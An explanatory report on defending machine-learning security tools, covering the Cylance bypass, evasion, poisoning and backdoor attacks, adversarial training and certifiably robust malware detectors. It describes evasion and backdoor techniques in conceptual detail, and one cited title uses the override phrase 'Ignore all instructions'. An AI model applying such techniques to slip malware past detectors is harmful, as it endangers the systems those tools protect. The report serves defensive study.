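# Adversarial Training, Continuous Monitoring and In-House Development as Defences for AI Security Tools

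## What are the three defences, and what are they meant to stop?

An AI security tool uses machine learning to detect or block threats. Examples include malware detectors, phishing filters, network monitors and face-recognition gates. Each examines an input (a program, an email, a stream of traffic, a face at a door) and decides whether to let it through. Because the input comes from outside, an attacker can shape it to cause a wrong decision. Technical papers call such an input an adversarial example.

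In November 2019 Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi proposed three defences for AI security tools in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword*. They said suppliers should build the systems in-house, train them against simulated attacks, and monitor them continuously by comparing them with a second copy that runs in controlled conditions. They were thinking mainly of systems that protect critical national infrastructure. Taddeo and Floridi worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, and McCutcheon worked at Britain's defence science laboratories.

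The problem is still current. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes techniques that malware authors are developing to obstruct or defeat automated analysis by AI.

### The Cylance case

CylancePROTECT is a security product whose antivirus component uses a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. In July 2019 researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber analysed it and found a bias in favour of one popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had introduced the bias by whitelisting certain files from the game, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers appended text strings from the game's main program to malicious files, which changed the files' scores enough for the product to let them pass.

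The method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Skylight's analysis, bypass and blog post took about a week in total. Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal", but not that there was a flaw. In its statement in CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Affected* (2019), Cylance said that it first learned of the problem on 18 July and had fully fixed it, and that customers received the fix automatically. The public warning, CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), lists the product as vulnerable before 21 July.

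Skylight's researchers did not contact Cylance before publishing because they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. They had a point, since a conventional flaw is in code that does something its programmer did not intend. Cylance's product was scoring files as designed, and the problem was which features it treated as signs that a file was safe. Cylance could close that one gap in days, but finding out how many similar gaps remained was much harder.

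### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The Cylance bypass is an example of evasion, in which an attacker gets a running system to classify a harmful input as harmless by changing only the input. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), researchers demonstrated deceptive inputs against spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to generate them for neural networks.

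Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to skew Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through. They did not need to break into Google, because the filter kept updating itself on the mail it received. Malware detectors can have the same weakness, because a supplier may train them on files from a shared threat-intelligence platform. Anyone can submit files to such a platform, and antivirus signatures or some other outside process supplies the labels.

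Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance, which Vassilev and colleagues note usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Poisoning that changes the answer for only a few chosen inputs is far harder to notice because it barely changes overall accuracy.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger appears. Otherwise, the model behaves as its owner expects. One research team poisoned face-recognition models so that physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings acted as triggers. Attackers can plant the rule through the training data. They can also tamper with the model or the training code, which is easier when a company outsources training.

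### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its structure, settings and training data. Few outsiders know that much, so researchers run white-box tests mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Real attacks often fall between the two. Skylight's researchers, for example, had studied both the product's engine and its model, so they knew far more than a black-box attacker would.

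Keeping the model's details secret helps the defender less than one might expect. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a surrogate, a model that imitates the target, and use it to prepare deceptive inputs. Inputs that fool the surrogate often fool the target too, apparently because models that learn the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Researchers used a surrogate to get past the security firm Proofpoint's email protection.

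Attacks also differ in what they alter. A malware detector usually converts a program into a list of numbers, called features, before judging it. These might record the file's size or the system functions the program calls. A feature-space attack alters those numbers, whether or not a real program could produce them. For example, it could set the file size to less than the size of the code inside the file, which is impossible in a real file. A problem-space attack alters the program itself while keeping it working.

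Images are easier to alter, since almost any small change to the pixels gives another valid image. But to fool a face-recognition system at a door, an attacker has to change something physical, as researchers did when they printed eyeglass frames that misled such systems. Security data is more constrained. Vassilev and colleagues cite two research groups, working on network traffic, malicious domains and phishing, who found that methods developed for images produced inputs that could not exist. Other researchers, however, built working problem-space attacks with Android malware.

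A detector may fail a feature-space test because of inputs no attacker could make, or pass one without being tested on the changes attackers do make, such as adding a block of text from a video game.

### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the system misclassifies after an attacker alters them. If a detector catches 200 malicious programs, and 50 of them get through after an attacker alters all 200, the rate is 25%. Programs that the detector missed from the start do not count, because the attack did not cause those misses. Skylight's figure of close to 90% is therefore an attack success rate only if the product had caught all 384 samples before they were altered.

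The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the system wrongly flags. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a company that scans a million harmless files a day gets 1,000 false alarms a day, which someone has to review or decide to ignore.

Neither the attack success rate nor the false positive rate means much alone. A detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. If Cylance's whitelisting was meant to avoid false alarms, it shows how trying to lower the false positive rate can give attackers a way in. Vassilev and colleagues argue that security tools need to miss very few threats and raise very few false alarms, and that trying to do both leaves models more open to attack.

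### Why a good test record does not justify trust

The 2019 proposal rests on a philosophical argument about trust. Taddeo and colleagues define trusting someone with a task as handing it over with little or no control over how they do it. Reliance also means handing the task over, but with some control, including the power to stop it. They define trustworthiness as the probability, predicted from past behaviour, that the other party will act as expected, together with a measure of the risk if it does not. Trust is justified only if one can assess trustworthiness and the probability is high enough.

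They then argue that nobody can assess the robustness of AI in cybersecurity, meaning its capacity to keep behaving as expected when someone has tampered with the input or the model. A full assessment would mean testing every possible change to the input, and there are far too many. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, tiny by modern standards, has 3<sup>784</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>374</sup>, if each pixel can only be made slightly lighter, made slightly darker or left unchanged. Tests before deployment can cover only a tiny fraction of these changes, so they give at best a partial indication of how the system will behave in use.

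A security tool's past performance does not show that it is secure. A year of good service shows how the tool handled that year's attacks, but next year's may be different. A good record also does not rule out a dormant backdoor, which would not affect the tool's performance until triggered. Even an attack in progress may go unnoticed. If an intruder uses crafted glasses to get through a face-recognition gate, the log may show only an ordinary match.

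This argument depends on there being an attacker as well as on the impossibility of exhaustive testing, since people rely on ordinary software that nobody tests exhaustively either. Random tests estimate how often a system fails on typical inputs, but an attacker searches for the failures and reuses them. A tool can therefore score 99.9% on a fair sample and still fail every time against someone who has found one of its weaknesses.

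The claim about testing also has an exception. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that a model's answer will stay the same for every change in a perturbation set, without trying each one. The perturbation set is all the changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. Vassilev and colleagues describe two approaches. Formal verification analyses the network itself, but it takes a lot of computation and works poorly on large models. Randomized smoothing takes the model's most likely answer under random noise, and typically guarantees that answer for only some inputs, against changes that are small by a particular measure of distance. It is hard to see how such a guarantee would have covered Skylight's trick, which left the malicious code in place and added a block of text after it.

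The dispute over the word "trust" seems less important than the argument about control. Taddeo and colleagues object to standards that aim at "trustworthy" AI because, on their definition, trust means giving up supervision. But a standard can use that word and still require supervision. NIST counts security and robustness among the elements of trustworthy AI, and in its taxonomy it tells organisations to keep monitoring at least one class of vulnerable models (compressed ones that run on phones and similar devices). The practical conclusion, whichever word is used, is that companies may delegate security work to AI provided that they keep watching it and can step in.

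### The three requirements

The first defence in the 2019 article is in-house development. Taddeo and colleagues argue that outside commercial services for developing and training AI make the most common attacks easier. A breach at a cloud provider, for example, could expose both the model and its training data. Standards for critical national infrastructure should therefore ensure that reliable suppliers design and develop their models in-house, and that they collect, curate and validate the data themselves and store it securely. "In-house" refers to the supplier, so a power company could still buy its malware detector, as long as the seller had built it without handing the model or the data to others. The requirement is meant mainly to stop poisoning, backdoors and the theft of information that would help with evasion. Taddeo and colleagues concede that it would not rule out every attack,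 and attacks by insiders are one obvious exception.

The next defence, adversarial training, means training a model on deceptive inputs, with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. It is mainly meant to stop evasion. Taddeo and colleagues describe it as a contest between AI systems that makes the defended system more robust and exposes its weaknesses. They add that the benefit depends on how refined the attacking model is, since the defended system learns little from a weak one. They therefore argue that standards should make the training compulsory and set appropriate levels of refinement, but the article does not propose a level or a way of measuring one.

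Monitoring covers what the other measures miss, and it has to run "24 hours a day, seven days a week". The supplier keeps a clone, which is a copy of the deployed system, in controlled conditions. Taddeo and colleagues distinguish this from a "digital twin", which simulates a system. Regular exercises that imitate real attacks establish the clone's normal behaviour, which becomes the baseline. When the deployed system departs from that baseline, an alert goes out, graded by seriousness. The comparison should catch attacks that change the running system, but if the model already had a backdoor when it was cloned, the clone would have it too.

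The divergence threshold is how large a divergence must be to set off an alert. Taddeo and colleagues leave it to be set case by case, according to the risk. A threshold of zero raises an alarm at any difference, which may cause too many false alarms for monitoring to be workable. A threshold that is too high lets real attacks pass. They nevertheless think zero could work for a system that meets the requirements on in-house development and adversarial training, because small divergences should then be rare and more likely to signal a real threat. They offer this as an expectation and give no measurements for it.

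The article is a four-page Perspective, a format for argument, and reports no trial of the package on any system. Taddeo and colleagues give no cost figures, though they accept that the three requirements may be too expensive for average commercial products and that small and medium-sized firms may adopt them only in part. For national security and defence, they argue, the requirements should apply in full, as preconditions for using AI at all. Their preprint traces the article to a March 2019 workshop on the ethics of AI in cybersecurity, which the defence laboratories co-hosted and helped to fund, so the proposal was addressed to states and their suppliers from the start. In the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity, say Oxford academics* (2019), Taddeo argued that attacks on critical infrastructure were dangerous enough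 to justify the higher investment, and urged policymakers to act.

### Who took the proposal up, and who qualified it

The most direct follow-up came from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. Its task force on AI and cybersecurity brought together seventeen private organisations, eight EU institutions, and universities and civil society groups. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021), recommended that standards and certification aim at reliable AI, and listed all three defences as the means. This is weaker support than it looks, because Taddeo sat on the task force's advisory board and wrote the section on trust and reliability, and the later policy section draws on the 2019 article.

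The task force did make one change, to the 2019 article's call for constant monitoring. Pupillo and colleagues instead recommend "parallel and dynamic monitoring or punctual checks", where "punctual" presumably means at particular moments. Such checks would be cheaper, and smaller firms might manage them. But they would lose much of the protection of constant monitoring, since a supplier could comply by testing occasionally and would miss any attack between tests.

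Another contributor to the same report, Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin, disputes the idea that AI systems are unknowable. She grants that nobody can say what each number inside a neural network means, but argues that people chose the model, the data and the tests, and that an auditor can check those choices at every stage. Such audits are a form of control that Taddeo and colleagues hardly discuss. They also suit in-house development, because a supplier that makes all the choices itself is well placed to document them.

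The EU has since addressed the threat in Article 15 of its 2024 AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Once the article applies to these systems, their providers will need measures, where appropriate, against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article does not prescribe adversarial training, a clone or in-house development.

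NIST's taxonomy is non-binding guidance, useful here largely for its warnings. Vassilev and colleagues point out that modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security, but the widely used machine-learning algorithms have none. Most defences are used "because they appear to work in practice", and new attacks may defeat them. One study bypassed ten methods for detecting deceptive inputs. Another defeated thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and adjusted to its responses. The original tests had often used weaker attackers.

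Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as three classes of defence against evasion that have proved resilient. Adversarial training is resource-intensive, however, and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Monitoring looks less promising. They cite a theoretical result that detecting deceptive inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. They also describe a theoretical construction for backdoors that no inspection could find. If it proves practical, buyers could not protect themselves by examining a finished model, and their security would depend heavily on who built it and whether the builder could trust its own staff.

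They also warn that papers on defences seldom share the same assumptions and methods. If one paper reports an attack success rate of 10% and another reports 40%, the lower rate may reflect a better defence or only a weaker attacker.

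## How does adversarial training work?

A classifier normally learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. In adversarial training, an attack alters those examples as the classifier learns, but their labels stay the same.

### The formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a single formula, which most later work uses in some form:

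min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)∼D</sub> [ max<sub>δ∈S</sub> L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. δ is a change to the input, which must come from the perturbation set S. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is badly wrong and small when it is right. E means the average over the data D.

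The inner part of the formula (max) searches for the permitted change to each input that makes the model's answer worst. The outer part (min) adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on these changed inputs as small as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula but permits no changes to the inputs.

If the loss is small even for the worst permitted change to an input, no permitted change will fool the model on that input, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. This guarantee is stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it depends on finding the true worst case, which the inner search only approximates in practice.

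### One round of training

For images, Mądry and colleagues ran the inner search with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). One round of training goes like this:

1. The training software takes a small batch of labelled examples.
2. It gives each example a random permitted change as a starting point.
3. It works out, for every number in the input, whether raising or lowering that number would increase the loss. It moves each number a small step in the harmful direction, and trims the change if it has gone past the permitted limit.
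4. It repeats the previous step several times. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2, and no pixel value could move by more than 8 in total on a scale of 0 to 255.
5. It shows the altered inputs to the model with their original labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

The next round attacks the updated model, so the search for the worst input starts again. A theorem from optimisation shows that adjusting the model against that input reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

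The repeated searching means that adversarial training takes, on average, 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. The model may also have to be bigger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every input.

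### Retraining and fine-tuning

Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish two versions that take less computation. In adversarial retraining, the developer runs an attack on the training data once, adds the results to the original data and trains the model again. This works for any kind of model, including decision-tree models, which do not provide the gradients that PGD needs. Its weakness is that all the attacks were aimed at the model as it was before retraining. In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer trains the model normally for most of the time and uses deceptive inputs only in a final stage.

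A developer can also repeat the retraining. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) attack the detector, add the successful attacks to its training data, retrain it, and repeat until almost no new attacks succeed. Their version of the formula also limits S to changes that leave the program working. In their small tests on three malware families, repeated rounds stopped far more attacks than a single retraining.

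A supplier could describe any of these methods as adversarial training, so a standard that required "adversarial training" without specifying the method would allow the weakest one, a single retraining on stored attacks.

### A worked example

A hypothetical malware detector adds 2 to a file's score for each suspicious feature, subtracts 1.5 for each harmless-looking one, and flags any file that scores 3 or more. A malicious program with three suspicious features scores 6. If its author adds three harmless-looking features, the score drops to 1.5 and the detector no longer flags the program.

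Now suppose the developer hardens the detector against an attacker who can add up to six harmless features. The inner search is trivial here because every addition lowers the score, so the worst case is always to add all six. For simplicity, suppose training can change only how much each harmless feature subtracts. It has to reduce that amount to 0.5, so that the malware with six additions scores exactly 3 and the detector still flags it.

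| File | Score before hardening | Score after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with three suspicious features | 6 (flagged) | 6 (flagged) |
| The same malware with three harmless features added | 1.5 (missed) | 4.5 (flagged) |
| The same malware with seven harmless features added | −4.5 (missed) | 2.5 (missed) |
| Legitimate program with two suspicious and two harmless features | 1 (passed) | 3 (wrongly flagged) |

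The old trick now fails, but seven additions still work because the developer assumed that nobody would add more than six. The developer also didn't consider removals. An attacker who can do without one of the suspicious features starts from 4 and needs only three additions to reach 2.5.

Real models behave similarly. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits while an attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The network's accuracy held up well against changes up to that limit but dropped sharply just beyond it. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Train your Antivirus* that training on one kind of change can even make a model weaker against other kinds. They argue that malware detectors should train on the full range of changes that attackers can make in practice, and possibly on nothing else.

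Even with the right perturbation set, adversarial training can leave gaps if the attack used in training searches that set badly. Suppose the attack in the example was allowed to add six features but never found a way to add more than three. Training would stop once each added feature subtracted only 1 from the score, because three additions would leave a score of 3. A real attacker who added four would score 2 and get through, even though the developer had meant to cover that case.

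Mądry and colleagues saw this happen with an attack that takes one large step instead of several small ones. When the permitted changes were large, networks trained on the one-step attack learned to recognise its narrow range of outputs and had no resistance to PGD. A weak search can also make a model look more robust in testing than it is. Their digit-reading network correctly classified 93.2% of images when the attack used one search of 40 steps, but 89.3% when the search took 100 steps and started from 20 different points. Taddeo and colleagues were therefore right that the benefit depends on how refined the attacking model is.

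### The cost in accuracy

The last row of the table is a false alarm. The program might be an installer that looks suspicious because it changes system settings, but also has a help file and a proper icon. Before hardening, the detector cleared it because of those harmless features. Raising the threshold enough to clear it again would also clear the malware with six additions, since both score 3. The harmless features were real evidence, but an attacker can fake them, so the hardened detector gives them less weight and does worse on legitimate files.

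Losses like this are common in practice. The larger CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used was 95.2% accurate on unaltered photographs after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes the same effect in Magika, a model that identifies file types. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training with a stronger attack lowered it to below 90%. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that stronger adversarial training lowered the share of malware that detectors caught.

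In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that for some tasks no training method can avoid the loss of accuracy. In the task they invented, each input contains one strong clue, which points to the right label 95% of the time, and many weak clues. Each weak clue is barely better than a coin toss, but their average is right more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on them. An attacker who can shift every clue slightly can make all the weak clues point the wrong way, but the strong clue is too big to flip.

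Under the theorem, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has an accuracy under attack of at most e × p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong clue is right. When p is 95%, the limit is 19 times e. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack.

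The reason is that the attack makes the strong clue disagree with the weak ones. In ordinary data they disagree about 5% of the time, and then the weak clues are right. A classifier with an error rate of only 1% must side with the weak clues in at least four-fifths of those cases. Under attack, siding with the weak clues is a mistake, so the classifier can be right in at most a fifth of the cases where the strong clue is correct, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. (With very little data, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could actually raise ordinary accuracy, particularly on handwritten digits, since the altered examples served as extra training data.)

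Whether real tasks look like this one is disputed. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard collections and found them far apart, except for a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair from different classes differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1, while the usual attack moves each value by 0.031. They proved that when classes are separated like this, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, though the proof does not show how to train one. They concluded that the trade-off is "not inherent" and blamed current training methods.

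Newer theoretical results differ on how much adversarial training harms a classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, consider classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, adversarial training moves the boundary away from the ideal one by at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the size of the permitted change, or a constant times ε if the ideal boundary is smooth. The harm is therefore small when ε is small, but their version for finite data needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified kind of transformer, adversarial training lowers ordinary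 accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

The optimistic results are of little use for malware detection because they assume that the attacker's changes are small. An attacker has to keep changes to a photograph small if a person is going to look at it, but nobody looks at the bytes of a program. In the worked example, malware with three harmless additions has the same features as a legitimate program with three suspicious and three harmless features. A detector that uses only those features cannot tell the two apart, however it was trained. It will either miss the malware or wrongly flag the legitimate program, and it needs better features to avoid both errors.

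### Why programs are harder than images

The PGD search makes a small change to every number in the input. That suits images, but against a malware detector it is a feature-space attack, and it may produce feature values that no real program could have, such as 12.3 imported functions.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formally describes this difficulty, called the inverse feature-mapping problem. A detector discards most of a program's information when it converts the program into features, and that process generally cannot be reversed. The altered program also has to keep working, and one change to it usually affects several features. To add a single harmless-looking function call, for example, an attacker may have to insert a piece of code that contains it, and the rest of that code adds "side-effect" features.

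The gap hampers attackers as well as defenders, though perhaps not by much. *PAD* (2023) mentions preliminary experiments in which side-effect features did not notably weaken attacks on one widely used set of Android features.

One solution is to search only among modifications that a malware author could actually make, from the start. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues do this for a detector that reads reports of how a program behaved in an isolated test environment. Their system learns by trial and error which of these modifications to try next, so every example it produces is possible.

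But realistic examples take much longer to make. In the malware tests of Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD took 0.002 seconds to produce one altered list of features, while an attack that modified real programs took 45.3 seconds, over 22,000 times as long. At that speed, one machine would need about 52 days to alter 100,000 programs once each, and continuous adversarial training constantly needs new versions. This is probably one reason so much malware research uses retraining. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that unrealistic examples worked well for detecting botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers), but hardly at all for malware.

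### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A certified detector comes with a proof that certain attacks cannot fool it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes such certificates as rigorous but often conservative, meaning that the model may withstand more attacks than the proof covers.

Randomized smoothing covers only small changes, but monotonic detectors can withstand large additions because their score can never fall when someone adds content. In the worked example, the developer could make the detector monotonic by having it ignore harmless features. The malware would then score 6 however many harmless features the attacker added. The legitimate program would score 4, so the developer would have to raise the threshold to 5 to let it through. The detector would then miss any malware with only two suspicious features.

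*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) works out when this guarantee holds. It lists the modifications an attacker can make and defines a detector as robust if no sequence of them can turn a flagged program into an unflagged one. A detector meets this definition if no modification can lower the value of any feature and raising a feature's value can never lower the detector's score. Every feature of the modified program is then at least as high as before, so the score is too, and the program stays flagged.

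Many common features fail this test. For example, an attacker can reduce the proportion of a file that consists of a particular byte by adding other bytes. The number of sections in a program passes, because an attacker can easily add sections but cannot easily remove them. Gimenez and colleagues ended up with 40 hand-picked features, compared with several thousand in EMBER, a standard feature set for Windows malware.

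The guarantee covers only the modifications on the list. The paper's list is based on the assumption that attackers don't have the malware's source code, which they could use to remove suspicious imports. That is reasonable for criminals who rent malware, but not for the people who wrote it. The security tool's developer also has to update the list as attackers learn new methods.

Making the models monotonic made them much worse at detecting malicious files. Gimenez and colleagues measured this by AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. On the 40 features, a neural network's AUC fell from 89.9% to 69.0% when it was made monotonic. The AUC of gradient-boosted trees, another common type of model, fell from 92.3% to 76.2%.

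It is not clear that this guarantee added much protection. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples, and none got past either monotonic model. But none got past the ordinary neural network on the same 40 features either, and the ordinary trees withstood the attacks on 99% of the samples. The choice of features accounted for nearly all the robustness in that test, and the proof added protection only against untested attacks. The guarantee does not apply to the EMBER features, because an attacker can lower their values. With those features, the monotonic network withstood the attacks on 71.5% of the samples, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network.

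They also prove a converse, that a developer can rewrite any robust detector as a monotonic one by processing its features in the right way. In principle, then, a monotonic detector can be as accurate as any other robust detector, if the developer can find the right features. Their system, ERDALT, learns the processing from examples of attacks. For instance, if attackers can swap one system function for an equivalent one, ERDALT can add the two counts together, so the total stays the same after the swap. On EMBER it reached an AUC of 93.0% and was robust for 96.0% of the samples, but its robustness is guaranteed only if its examples cover everything the attacker can do.

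A newer design keeps the guarantee with a smaller loss of performance. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, observe that many detectors, including the one in the worked example, add up evidence, so harmless features can cancel out suspicious ones. Their detector, MalSets, gives each feature a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position. Adding features can raise these maximums but never lower them. The final score uses no negative weights, so extra features can't lower it.

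Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on Android apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates. None of five attacks, which could each add up to 100 pieces of harmless code, got malware past it. The guarantee lowered its F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, by 20.2%. The other monotonic detectors they built on earlier designs lost between 22.8% and 64.9%. Even with its lower score, MalSets did better on ordinary apps than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison.

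The Cylance bypass worked by adding text, so a detector of this kind should have stopped it, provided the added text could not lower any of the detector's features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotonic classifiers did best when attackers could only insert content into a PDF, but classifiers trained against both insertions and deletions did better when attackers could do either. Herzog and colleagues say that MalSets does not cover attackers who remove malicious features while keeping the malware working, or who poison the training data.

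## Does adversarial training make malware detectors harder to fool?

Adversarial training is one of the few defences against evasion that has held up consistently in experiments, according to *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading and hardening malware detectors. However, most of these experiments test a detector only against the attack it was trained on, or a stronger version of that attack. The gains in such tests are large, but they are smaller and less reliable when the attacker uses a different method.

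### Training on working malware

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) ran one of the most thorough tests on Windows malware in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. Their detectors read a program's raw bytes instead of features chosen by experts. The main one, MalConv, is a neural network that reads up to two megabytes of a file. They used 278,316 programs first seen in 2020, about 223,000 for training and the rest for validation and testing. They counted a program as malicious if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it and harmless if none did. They left out programs that fell in between, so the dataset contained only fairly clear cases. Before any hardening, MalConv caught 96.1% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

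They used three white-box attacks, all of which keep the malware working:

- The replacement attack swaps instructions in the program for equivalent ones.
- The displacement attack moves blocks of code to another part of the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- The appending attack adds bytes to the end of the file.

Each attack uses the model's internals to choose the changes that lower the file's score most.

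The main obstacle was computing time. In earlier work, the replacement attack had taken an average of 4,424 seconds (about 74 minutes) per program. One pass through the training data needed 220,000 altered programs, which would have taken about 31 years at that speed. Lucas and colleagues sped up slow parts of the attack code, limited each attack to 10 rounds of changes instead of 200, and spread the work over more than 140 parallel workers on thirteen servers. A pass then took between one and ten days. Each worker fetched the latest version of the detector before starting an attack, so the process was much closer to full adversarial training than to a single retraining on stored attacks.

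Lucas and colleagues then attacked the hardened detectors with 100 malicious programs that had not appeared in training, allowing up to 200 rounds of changes. In the best case for each attack, the success rate fell from 90% to 5% for displacement, from 26% to 6% for replacement, and from 84% to 30% for appending. Each result comes from a separate detector trained on the attack used against it. With only 100 programs, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The researchers repeated each attack five times, which reduces the effect of chance in the attack but not in the choice of programs.

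Training on random changes of the same kinds did little to protect the detector. Developers of image classifiers often crop or rotate training photographs at random to make a model less sensitive to such changes, and Lucas and colleagues tried the equivalent for programs. Random displacement lowered the attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, whereas training on displacements chosen to fool the detector lowered it to 13% in a comparable run. Random appending lowered the rate from 84% to 79%, and random replacement did not lower it at all. Training on random changes also saved little time, and random replacement took longer.

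Weak attacks worked surprisingly well for training if they were the right kind. Training on a single round of displacement cut the success rate of the full attack from 90% to 30%, and training on ten rounds cut it to 9%. Training on attacks that could enlarge a file by only 1% also protected against attacks that could enlarge it by 5%. In these tests, the choice of attack mattered more than running it at full strength, whereas Taddeo and colleagues wanted standards to set how refined the attacking model must be.

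### The effect on ordinary detection

Full training on displacement or replacement only slightly reduced detection of unaltered malware, to about 95% at the same false positive rate. Training on the appending attack reduced it to 90.1%, so the detector missed 99 malicious files in every 1,000 instead of 39.

A stronger training attack could make the detector much worse. When Lucas and colleagues trained a detector on files with appended blocks of up to 5% of the file's size, it caught only 17% of ordinary malware. The appending attack's success rate rose to 94%, because keeping such a poor detector's false alarms at 0.1% required a threshold so lenient that altered malware could easily stay under it.

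A supplier that monitored only the attack success rate would also have stopped training too soon. After about a fifth of a pass through the data, detectors trained on displacement had most of their resistance to it, but they caught only 89.8% of ordinary malware. By the end of the pass they caught 94.8%.

### Cheaper training with broken programs

In 2024 Lucas, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, dropped the requirement that the altered programs work. Their method, GreedyBlock, overwrites between one and five blocks of a file with bytes chosen to mislead the detector. The altered file usually would not run, but takes far less time to produce. The method alters only one example in each training batch, to limit the harm to ordinary detection. In most versions they tried, it also blanks out random parts of the detector's input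 or internal signals during training, so that the detector cannot depend on a few bytes.

The table compares the most robust detector from each kind of training, judged by the most successful attack against it. The displacement and appending figures are higher than the averages above because they are for attacks that could enlarge the file by 5%.

| Trained on | Success of replacement | Success of displacement | Success of appending | Ordinary malware caught | Computing time |
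|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Replacement | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appending | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

The second row shows how testing against only one attack can mislead. A supplier could truthfully report that replacement fools its detector only 7% of the time, without mentioning that appending a block of bytes fools it 94% of the time. Training on displacement did halve the success of replacement, probably because both attacks rearrange code. But every detector trained on a single attack could still be fooled at least 71% of the time by one of the other two.

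Training on all three attacks brought the worst case down to 33%, at the price of missing more ordinary malware. GreedyBlock did better on both counts, with a worst case of 17% and no visible loss of detection, for about a sixteenth of the computing time. (Eleven days is a generous reading of the title's "hours", though some of the other GreedyBlock models took about a day.)

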